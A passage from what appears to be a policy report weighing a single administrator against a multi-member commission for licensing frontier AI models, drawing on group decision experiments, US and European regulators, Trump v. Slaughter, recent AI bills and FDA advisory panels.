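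They offer two explanations. People tend to bring up facts that support the choice they already prefer. And a fact that several people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows. A fact known to all four will come up 76 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, but a fact known to only one will come up 30 percent of the time. In a group of eight, a fact known to everyone will come up 94 percent of the time, and a fact known to only one will still come up 30 percent of the time.

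Disagreement at the start didn't solve the problem. In some groups, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that two members would lean towards B and two towards C, hoping the conflict would draw out more information. Those groups chose A no more often. Across the whole experiment, 31 groups began with at least three of the four members supporting the same candidate, and that candidate won in 30 of them.

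Later research has mostly confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, in which no group member starts with all the facts. They found that these groups were about eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Larger groups talked longer and spent more of that time on facts they all already knew.

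This is a problem for the idea of giving commissioners different evidence so that they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose four commissioners have read the developer's safety results and the fifth has spent two weeks with outside testers who broke the safeguards. If the fifth mentions this late in a meeting where the others already favour approval, it may not change any votes. The authority could require each commissioner to circulate written findings before anyone states a preference. The evidence supports getting the facts to everyone beforehand, though Stasser and Titus didn't test this procedure. Circulating findings may not be enough, because people also judge new facts in light of what they already prefer.

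One reason to expect a real commission to do better than the students is that commissioners can keep the file open during the discussion. Stasser and Titus collected the written descriptions beforehand, so the students had to argue from memory.

### The immigration board's switch to single members

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, reviews immigration judges' rulings on matters such as deportation and asylum. Panels of three members traditionally decided its cases. A 1999 rule let one member uphold simpler rulings without writing an opinion, and in August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft made single-member decisions the norm, with panels only for listed kinds of case.

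The backlog shrank from more than 50,000 cases to fewer than 40,000 in about two years, but some of the work moved to the federal courts. The share of Board decisions that immigrants challenged there soon rose from roughly one in twenty to about one in four. Petitions rose from under 2,000 in 2001 to more than 10,000 in 2005. Any estimate of the time saved by single-member review should subtract the time these cases then spent in court.

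Outcomes changed too. A 2003 study by the law firm Dorsey & Whitney for the American Bar Association found that the share of appeals the Board decided for the immigrant had fallen from about one in four to about one in ten. This doesn't show that the new decisions were worse, since the old panels could have been too generous.

Some judges thought the Board's decisions were worse. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that his court, the federal appeals court in Chicago, had reversed the Board at least in part in 40 percent of the 136 cases it had decided on the merits that year. The figure for other civil cases the government was defending was 18 percent. The Board's reversal rate was high, but it comes from a single court, with no comparison to the Board's own record before 2002.

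No one can say how much of the change came from having one member instead of three. Ashcroft also cut the Board from 23 seats to 11, set deadlines for decisions and stopped members from re-examining most factual findings for themselves. Members issued many decisions without reasons, which left the courts with less reasoning to uphold. The mix of cases reaching the courts also changed once many more people appealed.

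Under the 2002 rule, a single member could uphold a ruling, but overturning one usually required a panel of three. An overworked member therefore had a reason to uphold. Whatever caused the reversals, an AI licensing authority would create similar pressure to approve models if it let one official approve them but sent every proposed refusal to the full commission. Requiring the commission only for approvals would create pressure to refuse.

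### The same drugs in Europe and the United States

Drug regulation allows a comparison because a committee in Europe and individual officials in the United States judge the same products. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a committee with a member from each EU country decides whether to recommend a drug. It tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. Members who disagree can record a divergent opinion. The European Commission then grants or refuses the licence. In the United States, an FDA official signs the decision after staff have reviewed the application.

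The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency usually agree on whether to approve a new medicine. Kashoki and colleagues, a team from both agencies, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and reported in 2020 that they agreed in 91 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the measure. When the agencies disagreed, the most common reason was that they had reached different conclusions about whether the drug worked.

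Two regulators that each approved 90 percent of applications at random would still agree 82 percent of the time, so high agreement is less informative than it looks. For each drug, the two agencies also rely largely on the same company's trials, so both will be wrong if those trials are misleading. The comparison makes it hard to argue that a voting committee produces very different drug decisions, but it can't show which agency is right more often.

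Downing and colleagues compared review times in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. For drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the median first review took 303 days at the FDA and 366 at the EMA. The EMA's use of a committee is only one possible explanation for the two-month gap. The FDA employs its own reviewers, while the EMA relies on experts from national agencies. The EMA's committee has 210 days to assess an application, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The European Commission can then take up to 67 days, which is about as long as the gap. The FDA also aims to review priority drugs in six months instead of ten.

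Doctors, statisticians and chemists at the FDA write separate reviews before anyone signs a decision, so the decision isn't really the work of one person. On the European committee, two members from different countries lead the assessment. In practice, the comparison is between two large organisations that both collect several judgments and differ in who makes the final decision. An AI authority with few staff couldn't assume that its single administrator would perform like the FDA.

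### Rare decisions without quick feedback

An AI licensing authority might make a few dozen major decisions a year and wait years to learn whether some of them were right. It would never learn what most of the models it refused would have done. The students at Princeton saw their score after every round and played 40 or 90 rounds in under two hours. A commission will learn from its results much more slowly, if at all.

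A group's protection against one person's extreme mistake doesn't depend on feedback, because a majority can outvote a badly mistaken member on the first case. This is the experimental result most likely to apply to a commission, as long as the other members haven't made the same mistake. The size of the improvement will probably differ, because the experiments used students doing a task with a known correct answer, and experienced commissioners might make fewer extreme errors for a group to correct.

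The hidden-profile experiments resemble licensing more closely because each group weighed mixed evidence to make one decision, and nobody told the members afterwards whether they had chosen well. A commission would have more time and more at stake, but neither will help if the member with the crucial fact doesn't realise that the others lack it.

None of the laboratory experiments tested how people decide under outside pressure. Blinder and Morgan paid every member of a group according to the same score, and no student had to worry about a minister or a future employer. The experiments therefore don't show whether five commissioners would resist a determined government better than one administrator would. The immigration board doesn't settle this either, because the attorney general who changed its procedures also had the power to choose its members.

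## Choosing between one administrator and a commission

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency and the FAA each have a single administrator, while five-member commissions regulate nuclear power and the securities markets. The laboratory results modestly favour groups, but the students in those experiments never had to run a staff, wait for someone to fill an empty seat, or answer to a president who could dismiss them.

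### The case for each

The classic argument for putting one person in charge is Alexander Hamilton's defense of a single president in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788). Sharing an executive office among several people, he wrote, "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility." If an administrator licenses a model and someone later uses its weights to attack a hospital network, Congress knows whom to question. On a five-member commission, three members may have approved the license for three different reasons, and the two who objected may have written the license conditions that failed.

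An administrator can also sign a licence the day the staff finish their review. If the administrator resigns, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 normally lets the president name an acting replacement at once. The Act doesn't cover seats on most independent commissions, so a vacancy there usually lasts until the Senate confirms someone.

Consistency is a less obvious advantage of a single administrator. *The One and the Many* (1993), by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, describes a difficulty peculiar to groups. Suppose a statute allows a licence only if the weights are secure and the safeguards hold up under attack. One of three commissioners thinks both are true and votes to approve. The second trusts the security but doubts the safeguards, the third does the reverse, and both vote to refuse. The commission therefore refuses the licence, although a majority thinks the weights are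 secure and a majority thinks the safeguards hold. The developer can't tell what to fix, and a court would struggle to find a reason for the refusal that most of the commission accepted. A single administrator can be inconsistent from one case to the next, but won't have this problem.

One argument for a commission is accuracy, since a majority can outvote a badly mistaken member. Another is that commissioners have colleagues to check them and a lone director does not. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, made this second argument in 2016 when he ruled against the structure of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director the president could not freely dismiss. The full appeals court reversed that part of his ruling in 2018.

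Commissions can also give policy more continuity. If five members serve staggered seven-year terms, about three seats come up during a four-year presidency. The Federal Reserve's seven governors have 14-year terms, so only two seats come up in that time. A new president can replace an administrator on the first day, and developers partway through an application might then face different requirements. Early resignations can change these numbers, and fixed terms provide little continuity if the president can dismiss members at will.

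A commission may also better resist capture, the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it regulates, because an applicant has to win over three commissioners instead of one official. But the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that commissions were especially prone to capture. He thought independence from the president left them without a political ally strong enough to stand up to the industry, and after the first years of public enthusiasm they drifted towards the firms they dealt with every day. His argument would apply with some force to an AI authority, which would deal with a handful of very rich companies and hire from the same small pool of experts as those companies.

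### What the Three Mile Island inquiries recommended

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two inquiries then examined the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the five-member body that had licensed the plant. Both recommended replacing the five members with one administrator.

President Carter appointed the first inquiry, a panel of twelve chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that neither it nor the five commissioners were sure what the commissioners were supposed to do. Below them, large offices shared little information. A similar valve had failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, but no warning had reached the Three Mile Island operators. The commissioners had also cut themselves off from their own staff by reading the rules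 on impartiality in licensing cases more strictly than they needed to.

The Kemeny Commission wanted an administrator from outside the agency, with a long term that didn't coincide with the president's but no protection from dismissal. The administrator would have wide authority over staff and organisation, but wouldn't rely only on the staff for advice, because the panel also wanted to keep and strengthen the NRC's outside committee of reactor experts.

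The NRC commissioned the second inquiry itself and put a Washington lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, in charge. His report of January 1980 agreed with Kemeny's panel about the structure and criticised the management at least as harshly, finding that there was hardly any. It concluded that five commissioners of equal standing could not run a large safety programme and that nobody else had clear authority to run it.

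Carter kept the commission. Under his Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, all five members remained responsible for rules, broad policy, and formal orders and rulings. The chair became the agency's chief executive and spokesman, directed the staff through an executive director, and would take over the commission's powers in an emergency at a particular plant. If members disagreed about whether a question belonged to the chair or the commission, a majority would settle it.

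The agreement between two separate inquiries carries some weight, particularly since the NRC had paid for one of them. But both studied a single agency after a single accident, and neither could observe how an administrator would have done. Most of the failings they found concerned management, and an administrator could also have missed the Davis-Besse warning if the offices below had failed to pass it up. Their findings are strong evidence against having five people run an agency together, but weaker evidence against having five people vote on licences while someone else runs it.

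An AI authority could divide the work more sharply than Carter did. An administrator could manage the staff and decide on hosted services, while a commission could vote only on publishing weights, where a mistake is permanent. The legislature would have to specify who classifies each application, since the administrator could otherwise keep hard cases away from the commission.

### Chairs who control the staff

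Carter's compromise solved one problem but made it more likely that a chairman would keep information from the other commissioners. Gregory Jaczko chaired the NRC from 2009 to 2012. In June 2011 the agency's inspector general reported on his decision to wind down the review of a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The inspector general found that Jaczko had acted within his authority, but had not been forthcoming with other commissioners about what their support for a budget document would mean. The report also described him as controlling what information reached them. Because he decided which matters were policy and which were administration, his colleagues couldn't be sure they were hearing about everything they were entitled to vote on.

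That October the other four commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to the White House to complain about him. Jaczko announced his resignation the following May. The 1980 plan required the chair to keep the commission fully informed and let a majority settle disputes over who decided what, but the majority could use that power only on questions it knew about.

The same is true outside nuclear power. The chair of the Federal Communications Commission decides which proposals come up for a vote. In 2008 the Democratic staff of a House committee accused Kevin Martin, the Republican chair, of withholding information from colleagues and having staff rewrite a report on cable television prices to reach the conclusion he favoured. The accusation came from political opponents, but any chair who controls the staff could do what it describes.

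In the jury theorem's terms, a chair with this much control produces correlated error. If the chair's office edits the only summary of the safety tests, an error in it will mislead five commissioners at once, and their votes will add little to the chair's own. The leaders in Blinder and Morgan's laboratory groups had no such control. A statute could give every commissioner direct access to the full application file, a technical adviser whom the chair can't reassign, and the right to put an item on the agenda jointly with one colleague. These rights would also slow the agency somewhat, and slowness was the complaint in 1979.

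### Rules against private discussion

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires most federal commissions to deliberate in public. The Act defines a meeting as any discussion of official business that settles or leads to a decision and includes enough members to act for the agency. Commissions must normally announce meetings a week ahead. Members may close a meeting for reasons such as national security or trade secrets, but they must vote to do so and keep a transcript or similar record.

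On a five-member commission with a quorum of three (the minimum needed for a valid decision), any two members may talk privately, but three may not if the talk would settle agency business. On a three-member commission with a quorum of two, that restriction applies to any two members. A legislature that chooses three members to save money or time therefore makes informal discussion harder.

Commissioners have adapted by circulating written votes, sending their aides to negotiate and talking in pairs. Talking in pairs takes much longer than addressing the whole group. David Welborn and two other political scientists studied the Act for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure. They reported in 1984 that members were making decisions less through joint discussion and more by working separately.

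Rules on commission meetings could seriously hinder AI licensing if commissioners have looked at different evidence and need to tell one another what they found. Much of the discussion would involve trade secrets or cyber weapons, so the commission could often meet in private, but it would still need to follow the procedure for closing a meeting. A single administrator faces none of these restrictions and can meet with six advisers at an hour's notice.

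### Tied votes and empty seats

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the campaign finance laws. It has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes for most actions. Congress designed it so that neither party could use it against the other. Ann Ravel, a Democratic member, reported in 2017 that the commission had deadlocked on 2.9 percent of substantive votes in the enforcement cases it closed in 2006 and on 30 percent in 2016. Ravel was on one side of many of these ties, and a split vote can reflect an honest disagreement about the law. But the commission worked much less well once its members stopped agreeing, even though its rules on membership and voting had not changed in those ten years.

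A tied vote at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) means no action against the accused. In an AI licensing authority, a tied vote on granting a licence would mean no licence, and a tied vote on suspending one would leave the model in use. An odd number of seats avoids ties only while every seat is full. If one of five seats is empty and the remaining members each independently judge correctly 70 percent of the time, they split two to two in 26.5 percent of cases. A statute could give the chair a casting vote, but this would add to the chair's power.

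Losing too many members can stop a commission from making decisions. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose work includes licensing gas pipelines, lost its quorum in February 2017 after its chair resigned. In its last days with three members, it delegated some routine work to staff, but contested pipeline applications had to wait until August.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, fared far worse. It lost its quorum in January 2017, and its one remaining member, Mark Robbins, kept reading cases and writing votes that could not take effect until another member joined. No one had joined when his term ended in 2019, so his votes lapsed and the board had no members. When two new members took office in March 2022, about 3,800 cases were waiting.

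| Body | Quorum | Period without one | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 3 of 5 | February to August 2017 | About 6 months |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2 of 3 | January 2017 to March 2022 | About 5 years and 2 months |
| Federal Election Commission | 4 of 6 | September 2019 to June 2020 | About 9 months |
| National Labor Relations Board | 3 of 5 | January to December 2025 | About 11 months, with short breaks |

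These are four of the worse cases, and most commissions have a quorum most of the time. Still, a gap without a quorum could cancel out the time a well-designed procedure saves. The earlier authority receives 100 applications a year, 90 of them for safe models. A six-month gap would delay 45 safe models by an average of thirteen weeks, or 585 weeks in total, before anyone starts on the backlog. That is more than the 504 weeks of delay that the advisory committee in the first example caused across all 100 applications.

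Letting members stay on until their successors arrive prevents many of these gaps, as does authorizing staff in advance to make routine decisions, though the statute has to allow this clearly. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, delegated its powers to a group of three members and carried on with two when the third seat fell vacant. The two decided nearly 600 cases before the Supreme Court ruled in *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010) that they had lacked the authority to do so.

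### Party-balance rules

Many US commissions limit how many members may belong to one party. In *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), the legal scholars Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel used appointees' political donations to estimate their views. They found that in recent decades the members whom presidents appointed from the other party tended to hold that party's views. Sceptics had long suspected that presidents got round the limit by choosing people from the other party who agreed with them. One reason for the finding is that the parties have sorted by ideology, so a Republican president looking for a conservative Democrat now has few to choose from.

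Political donations only roughly predict how someone will vote on a technical question. It also isn't clear that party balance would produce useful disagreement in AI licensing, because views about frontier AI don't yet follow party lines closely. The two bills that would let a department halt a frontier model, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, each have one Democratic and one Republican sponsor in the House. A commission with three Democrats and two Republicans might agree entirely on how to interpret a safety test. If the parties do divide over AI, a balanced commission would have more varied views but also be more likely to deadlock. An odd number of seats would reduce that risk.

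The usual rule also doesn't guarantee the minority party any seats. It only limits how many seats the larger party can hold, so a president can comply by leaving the others empty. A five-member commission with three members from the president's party and two vacancies follows the rule and still has a quorum.

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

Until recently, the strongest legal reason to choose a commission in the United States was that Congress could bar the president from removing its members except for stated misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court upheld this "for-cause" protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) but rejected it for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). A drafter who wanted an independent regulator therefore had to choose a commission.

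The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities, without claiming that she had neglected her duties. The Court upheld her removal by six votes to three. The FTC writes rules, brings lawsuits and imposes penalties. The majority held that this is executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to remove whoever uses it.

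Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that the majority had claimed the right to settle one of the country's oldest debates. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but was uneasy about the consequences. He pointed out that Congress had also given these agencies large legislative and judicial powers, all of which the president now controls (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

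The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently on the same day. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before her appointment. In *Trump v. Cook* the Court voted five to four to leave in place a lower court's order that kept her in office while the case continued. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's reading would in effect turn a for-cause protection into employment at will. The ruling is narrow. According to Bomboy, it depended on whether Cook had a chance to respond before her dismissal, and it left open whether Trump could lawfully remove her after hearing her response.

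Congress probably could not give an AI commission the Federal Reserve's protection. The Court relied on what it called the Fed's "unique historical status and role," which a new licensing authority would lack. Granting, refusing and suspending licences also looks much more like the FTC's work than like setting interest rates. Gibson Dunn notes that the Court left other questions open, including protections for judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. Congress might therefore be able to protect a tribunal that hears developers' appeals, even if it can't protect the commission that makes the first decision. The ruling applies only to federal officials, so American states and other countries can still protect their commissioners if their own constitutions allow it.

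### What survives when members can be dismissed

In most cases a president won't care which way a commission votes. A dispute over whether a medium-sized developer's monitoring is good enough will rarely reach the White House, so in such disputes the commission keeps whatever accuracy it gains from having five members. The *Slaughter* ruling matters in the few cases where a president does care, and these are likely to involve the most capable models.

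A commission still makes interference slower and more visible. A president who wants a particular licence can dismiss a reluctant administrator and have an acting one sign it the same day. Suppose a five-member commission refuses the licence by three votes to two. If the statute requires a majority of those taking part, with a quorum of three, the president can dismiss two of the three opponents, and the commission will then approve the licence by two votes to one. If the statute requires three votes to approve, however many members take part, the dismissals do not change the outcome until the Senate confirms a new member willing to approve the licence.

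A fixed number of votes has the opposite effect on a suspension. If three members want to suspend a dangerous model's licence and the statute requires three votes, the president can block them by dismissing one. A legislature worried about a president who favours a developer might require a fixed number of votes to grant a licence but only a majority of those present to suspend one. The second rule also makes hasty suspensions easier, and a legislature worried about a president hostile to a developer would want the two rules swapped.

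Dismissals can also leave a commission without a quorum. In January 2025 Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left two members when the law required three. Apart from short periods when courts reinstated her, the board couldn't decide cases until new members joined in December. If this happened to an AI authority, nobody could grant or suspend a licence until the Senate confirmed new members, unless the statute had delegated those powers.

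Commissioners who know about these possibilities may adjust their votes even if no one is dismissed. How often this happens is hard to measure, because a member who gives way quietly leaves the same record as one who was persuaded.

### Who would decide under the AI bills

Most of the AI proposals before Congress at the end of November 2026 would create powers to intervene after a developer has built a model, but would not require a license to release it. They still show whom legislators would trust to stop a release.

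The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license private organisations that check the safety practices of the largest developers, but would not require licences for the models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license these organisations, and panels of experts would advise on the licences.

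The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary first but wouldn't need that official's agreement. No expert panel would take part, so the bill provides more outside advice on who may inspect developers than on whether to halt a model.

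That consultation is a weak second judgment for another reason. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), so the Under Secretary may hesitate to object to the Secretary's decisions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this heavily burdened office in a single line of its definitions.

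The bill puts some checks on the Secretary. A licensed checker that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary, so a warning can come from outside the department. The Secretary must publish written reasons for a final order and explain any redactions, and a federal court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The bill also forbids every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by another route on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still dismiss a Secretary who refused to act, and might use other laws if the stated reason were different, as with the export-control directive of June 2026.

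Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet signed on. The reported changes would let stricter state laws survive, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. None of them would remove the Secretary's emergency power. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text was still unreleased, so the final version could differ.

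The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which also has a single head. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would report serious incidents, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. These consultations reach further than the FRONTIER Act's because the officials work outside the deciding department and may have different information, but they all still answer to the same president.

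Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal comes closest to licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a public charter, reapproved every ten years, and that high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. A new National AI Charter Authority, advised by a bipartisan council of state attorneys general, would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve the larger ones. The proposal is so far an outline, and no bill has been introduced.

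| Proposal | What it would control | Who would decide | Whom they would consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private safety checkers | Under Secretary of Commerce | Expert panels |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Emergency orders against models | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Emergency orders against models | No reported change | No reported change |
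| AI Kill Switch Act | Slowdowns and shutdowns after incidents | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce and intelligence officials |
| Jayapal's framework | Charters for companies worth $1 billion or more | Congress | Not reported |
| Jayapal's framework | Charters for smaller companies | National AI Charter Authority | State attorneys general |

Jayapal modelled her system on the oversight of national banks, but there a single official, the Comptroller of the Currency, grants the charters. Having Congress decide the largest companies' charters would involve 535 people and be very slow. Congress can normally make a legally binding decision only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president, so each charter could become a separate legislative fight. Early American states chartered banks through individual bills, and many gave up the practice in the nineteenth century,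 partly because it invited favouritism and bribery.

The two introduced bills let a department decide whether to halt a model, and neither creates a commission. There is a reasonable argument for this in an emergency, when waiting for a third commissioner to respond could be harmful. The arrangement is less suitable for ordinary licences, where there is time to collect more than one judgment. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's overview, identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

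Anthropic's own draft bill would have a judge decide whether to issue the order. This is attractive after *Slaughter* because an ordinary federal judge holds office for life and the president can't dismiss one for an unwelcome ruling. But the decision would still rest with one person, who usually has no technical staff and relies on what the parties present. If no one but the government could request the order, a president who wanted a dangerous model left alone could tell officials not to request it.

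## Calling an advisory panel case by case: the US drug regulator

An official can get a second opinion on an application from an advisory committee without sharing the decision. The FDA has done this with drugs for decades. It calls a panel of outside experts for only some applications, and its own officials always make the decision. The panels usually vote in public, so researchers can compare hundreds of votes with what the agency then did.

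### From calling a meeting to the vote

FDA staff choose which drugs go to a panel. A 2007 statute requires the agency only to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a panel before approving it or explain in its decision letter why it didn't. Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer drug reviews for many years, used the cancer panel mostly for "problem" applications, according to Pink Sheet's *The Pazdur Effect*. His reviewers generally skipped the panel when they wanted to act quickly on a drug that patients badly needed.

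The agency also picks the members. Standing members serve for up to four years, and a 1972 law on federal advisory committees requires a "fairly balanced" membership. Staff can add temporary voting members for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 88 drug meetings and found that half of the voting members were temporary. An agency that chooses half a panel after reading the application could choose people likely to agree with it. The majority of temporary members matched the FDA's later decision in 87.5 percent of meetings, and the majority of standing members did so in 80.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the FDA picks temporary members who will agree with it, but it doesn't rule out the practice.

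Staff write the questions too. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the wording varied a lot between meetings. Some panels voted on whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and others on whether approval should wait for another trial. The same member could reasonably answer yes to both, which would count as favourable at one meeting and unfavourable at the other. An AI authority would have the same power over its panel. "Do the tests show that this model is safe to release?" and "Should release wait until outside testers have finished?" could produce opposite votes on the same file.

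Before the meeting, the company and the FDA staff each write a briefing paper, which the agency publishes at least two business days ahead. At the meeting, both present their analysis, and members of the public, often patients, have at least an hour to speak. The Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, an advocacy group's defence of the panels, describes about three hours of questions, discussion and voting. A typical panel has about a dozen medical experts, at least one patient or consumer representative, and an industry representative who can't vote. Members explain their votes for the record, and the agency publishes a transcript, but it doesn't have to follow the panel's advice.

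### How often the agency follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross studied 376 votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019). The agency's decision differed from the panel's advice in 22 percent of them. Daval and colleagues looked only at drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The table separates favourable from unfavourable votes and adds an older count from *FDA Advisory Committee Outcomes*, by Ma, Singh and colleagues, four consultants at McKinsey.

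| Study | Votes | Favourable votes followed | Unfavourable votes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, new drugs, 2001–2010 | 63 | 88% | 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues, all products, 2008–2015 | 376 | 77% | 81% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs, after one year | 215 | 85% | 88% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs, by November 2022 | 207 | 97% | 67% |

*FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (MedCity News, 2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than its panel in three quarters of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found. This is mainly because most panel votes were favourable, which gave the agency more chances to be stricter. The FDA departed from favourable and unfavourable votes at similar rates, 23 percent and 19 percent.

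When the FDA refused a product that a panel had supported, it often approved it later. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency refused 48 such new products and later approved 29 of them. As the last row of the table shows, the FDA also eventually approved many drugs that panels had voted against, often after companies had produced new evidence. Daval and colleagues therefore warn against treating all of these approvals as overrulings. Within a year of the vote, the agency had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs with unfavourable votes.

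The record is different for safety problems with drugs already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found 27 votes on measures such as new warnings or withdrawals. The agency departed from the panel's advice in 13 of them, nearly always by failing to take the step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time, found that the agency followed 23 of 26 safety votes. The panels may have been right about the danger and the agency merely slow, but delay is dangerous when people are already using a product. An AI authority that asked a panel whether to suspend a licence would have to act on the answer much faster.

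The agency departed from divided panels more often than from united ones. Media coverage and statements by public speakers made no detectable difference.

### Whether panels prevent mistakes

The agreement rate of 86 percent is well above the 55 percent expected if the FDA had ignored the panels in the one-year figures and approved the same share of drugs at random. But agreement can't show that the panels prevented errors. Daval and colleagues give three possible explanations for it: the panel persuaded the agency, the panel correctly guessed what the agency would do anyway, or the agency arranged the meeting to get the answer it wanted.

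The panel and the agency also rely on the same trials from the company, as the American and European regulators do. If those trials mislead both the panel and the agency, the resulting mistaken approval counts as agreement between them.

A better test would compare what the staff intended before the meeting with what the agency did afterwards. The FDA rarely reveals what its staff intended, but a memo of August 2026 did. The agency had twice rejected Tudriqev, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma, and its reviewers had called the main trial's data "not interpretable" in their briefing paper. A panel voted 10–3 in favour. BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* reports that the reviewers had still agreed on a third rejection, and that a senior official overruled them, giving the vote considerable weight.

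The panel almost certainly changed that decision. It is harder to say whether the change was an improvement, because results from the trial meant to confirm the benefit aren't due until September 2030. The panel may have prevented a mistaken refusal or persuaded the agency to grant a mistaken approval.

Political scientists have tried to study outcomes more directly. Susan Moffitt argued in 2010 that the FDA uses committees partly to protect its reputation, avoid embarrassment and fill gaps in its own knowledge. If so, the drugs sent to panels are unusually troublesome. In *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, Lavertu and Weimer (2011) studied how the agency uses committees when deciding on drugs and devices, and how their advice influences policy, though influential advice can still be wrong. Moffitt later wrote a book chapter on whether public committees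 improve the FDA's decisions, described in The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*.

Panels can look harmful even when they help if drugs that went to a panel are compared with drugs that did not by how often the agency has to issue warnings or withdraw them after approval, because panels review the harder cases. Suppose 5 percent of the drugs that skip a panel later cause serious safety problems, and 20 percent of those sent to panels would do so without a meeting. If the panels cut this to 12 percent, they have prevented many injuries, yet the drugs they reviewed still cause problems at more than twice the rate of the others. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the type of drug, but reviewers often call a panel because something in the file worries them, and that worry may not appear in any dataset.

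An AI authority could improve on this from the start by having its staff record a provisional decision before each panel meets, which would show how often the panel's advice changes the decision. It could also draw lots to decide which borderline applications go to a panel. After a few years, it could compare later incidents between the applications that went to a panel and those that did not, although with a few dozen decisions a year the numbers would stay small. The authority would have to accept that some borderline models went without a panel.

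### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until 2007, FDA panel members generally announced their votes one after another, so those who voted late already knew how most of the others had voted. The agency then switched to having members vote simultaneously and explain their votes afterwards, and it issued guidance on the procedure in 2008.

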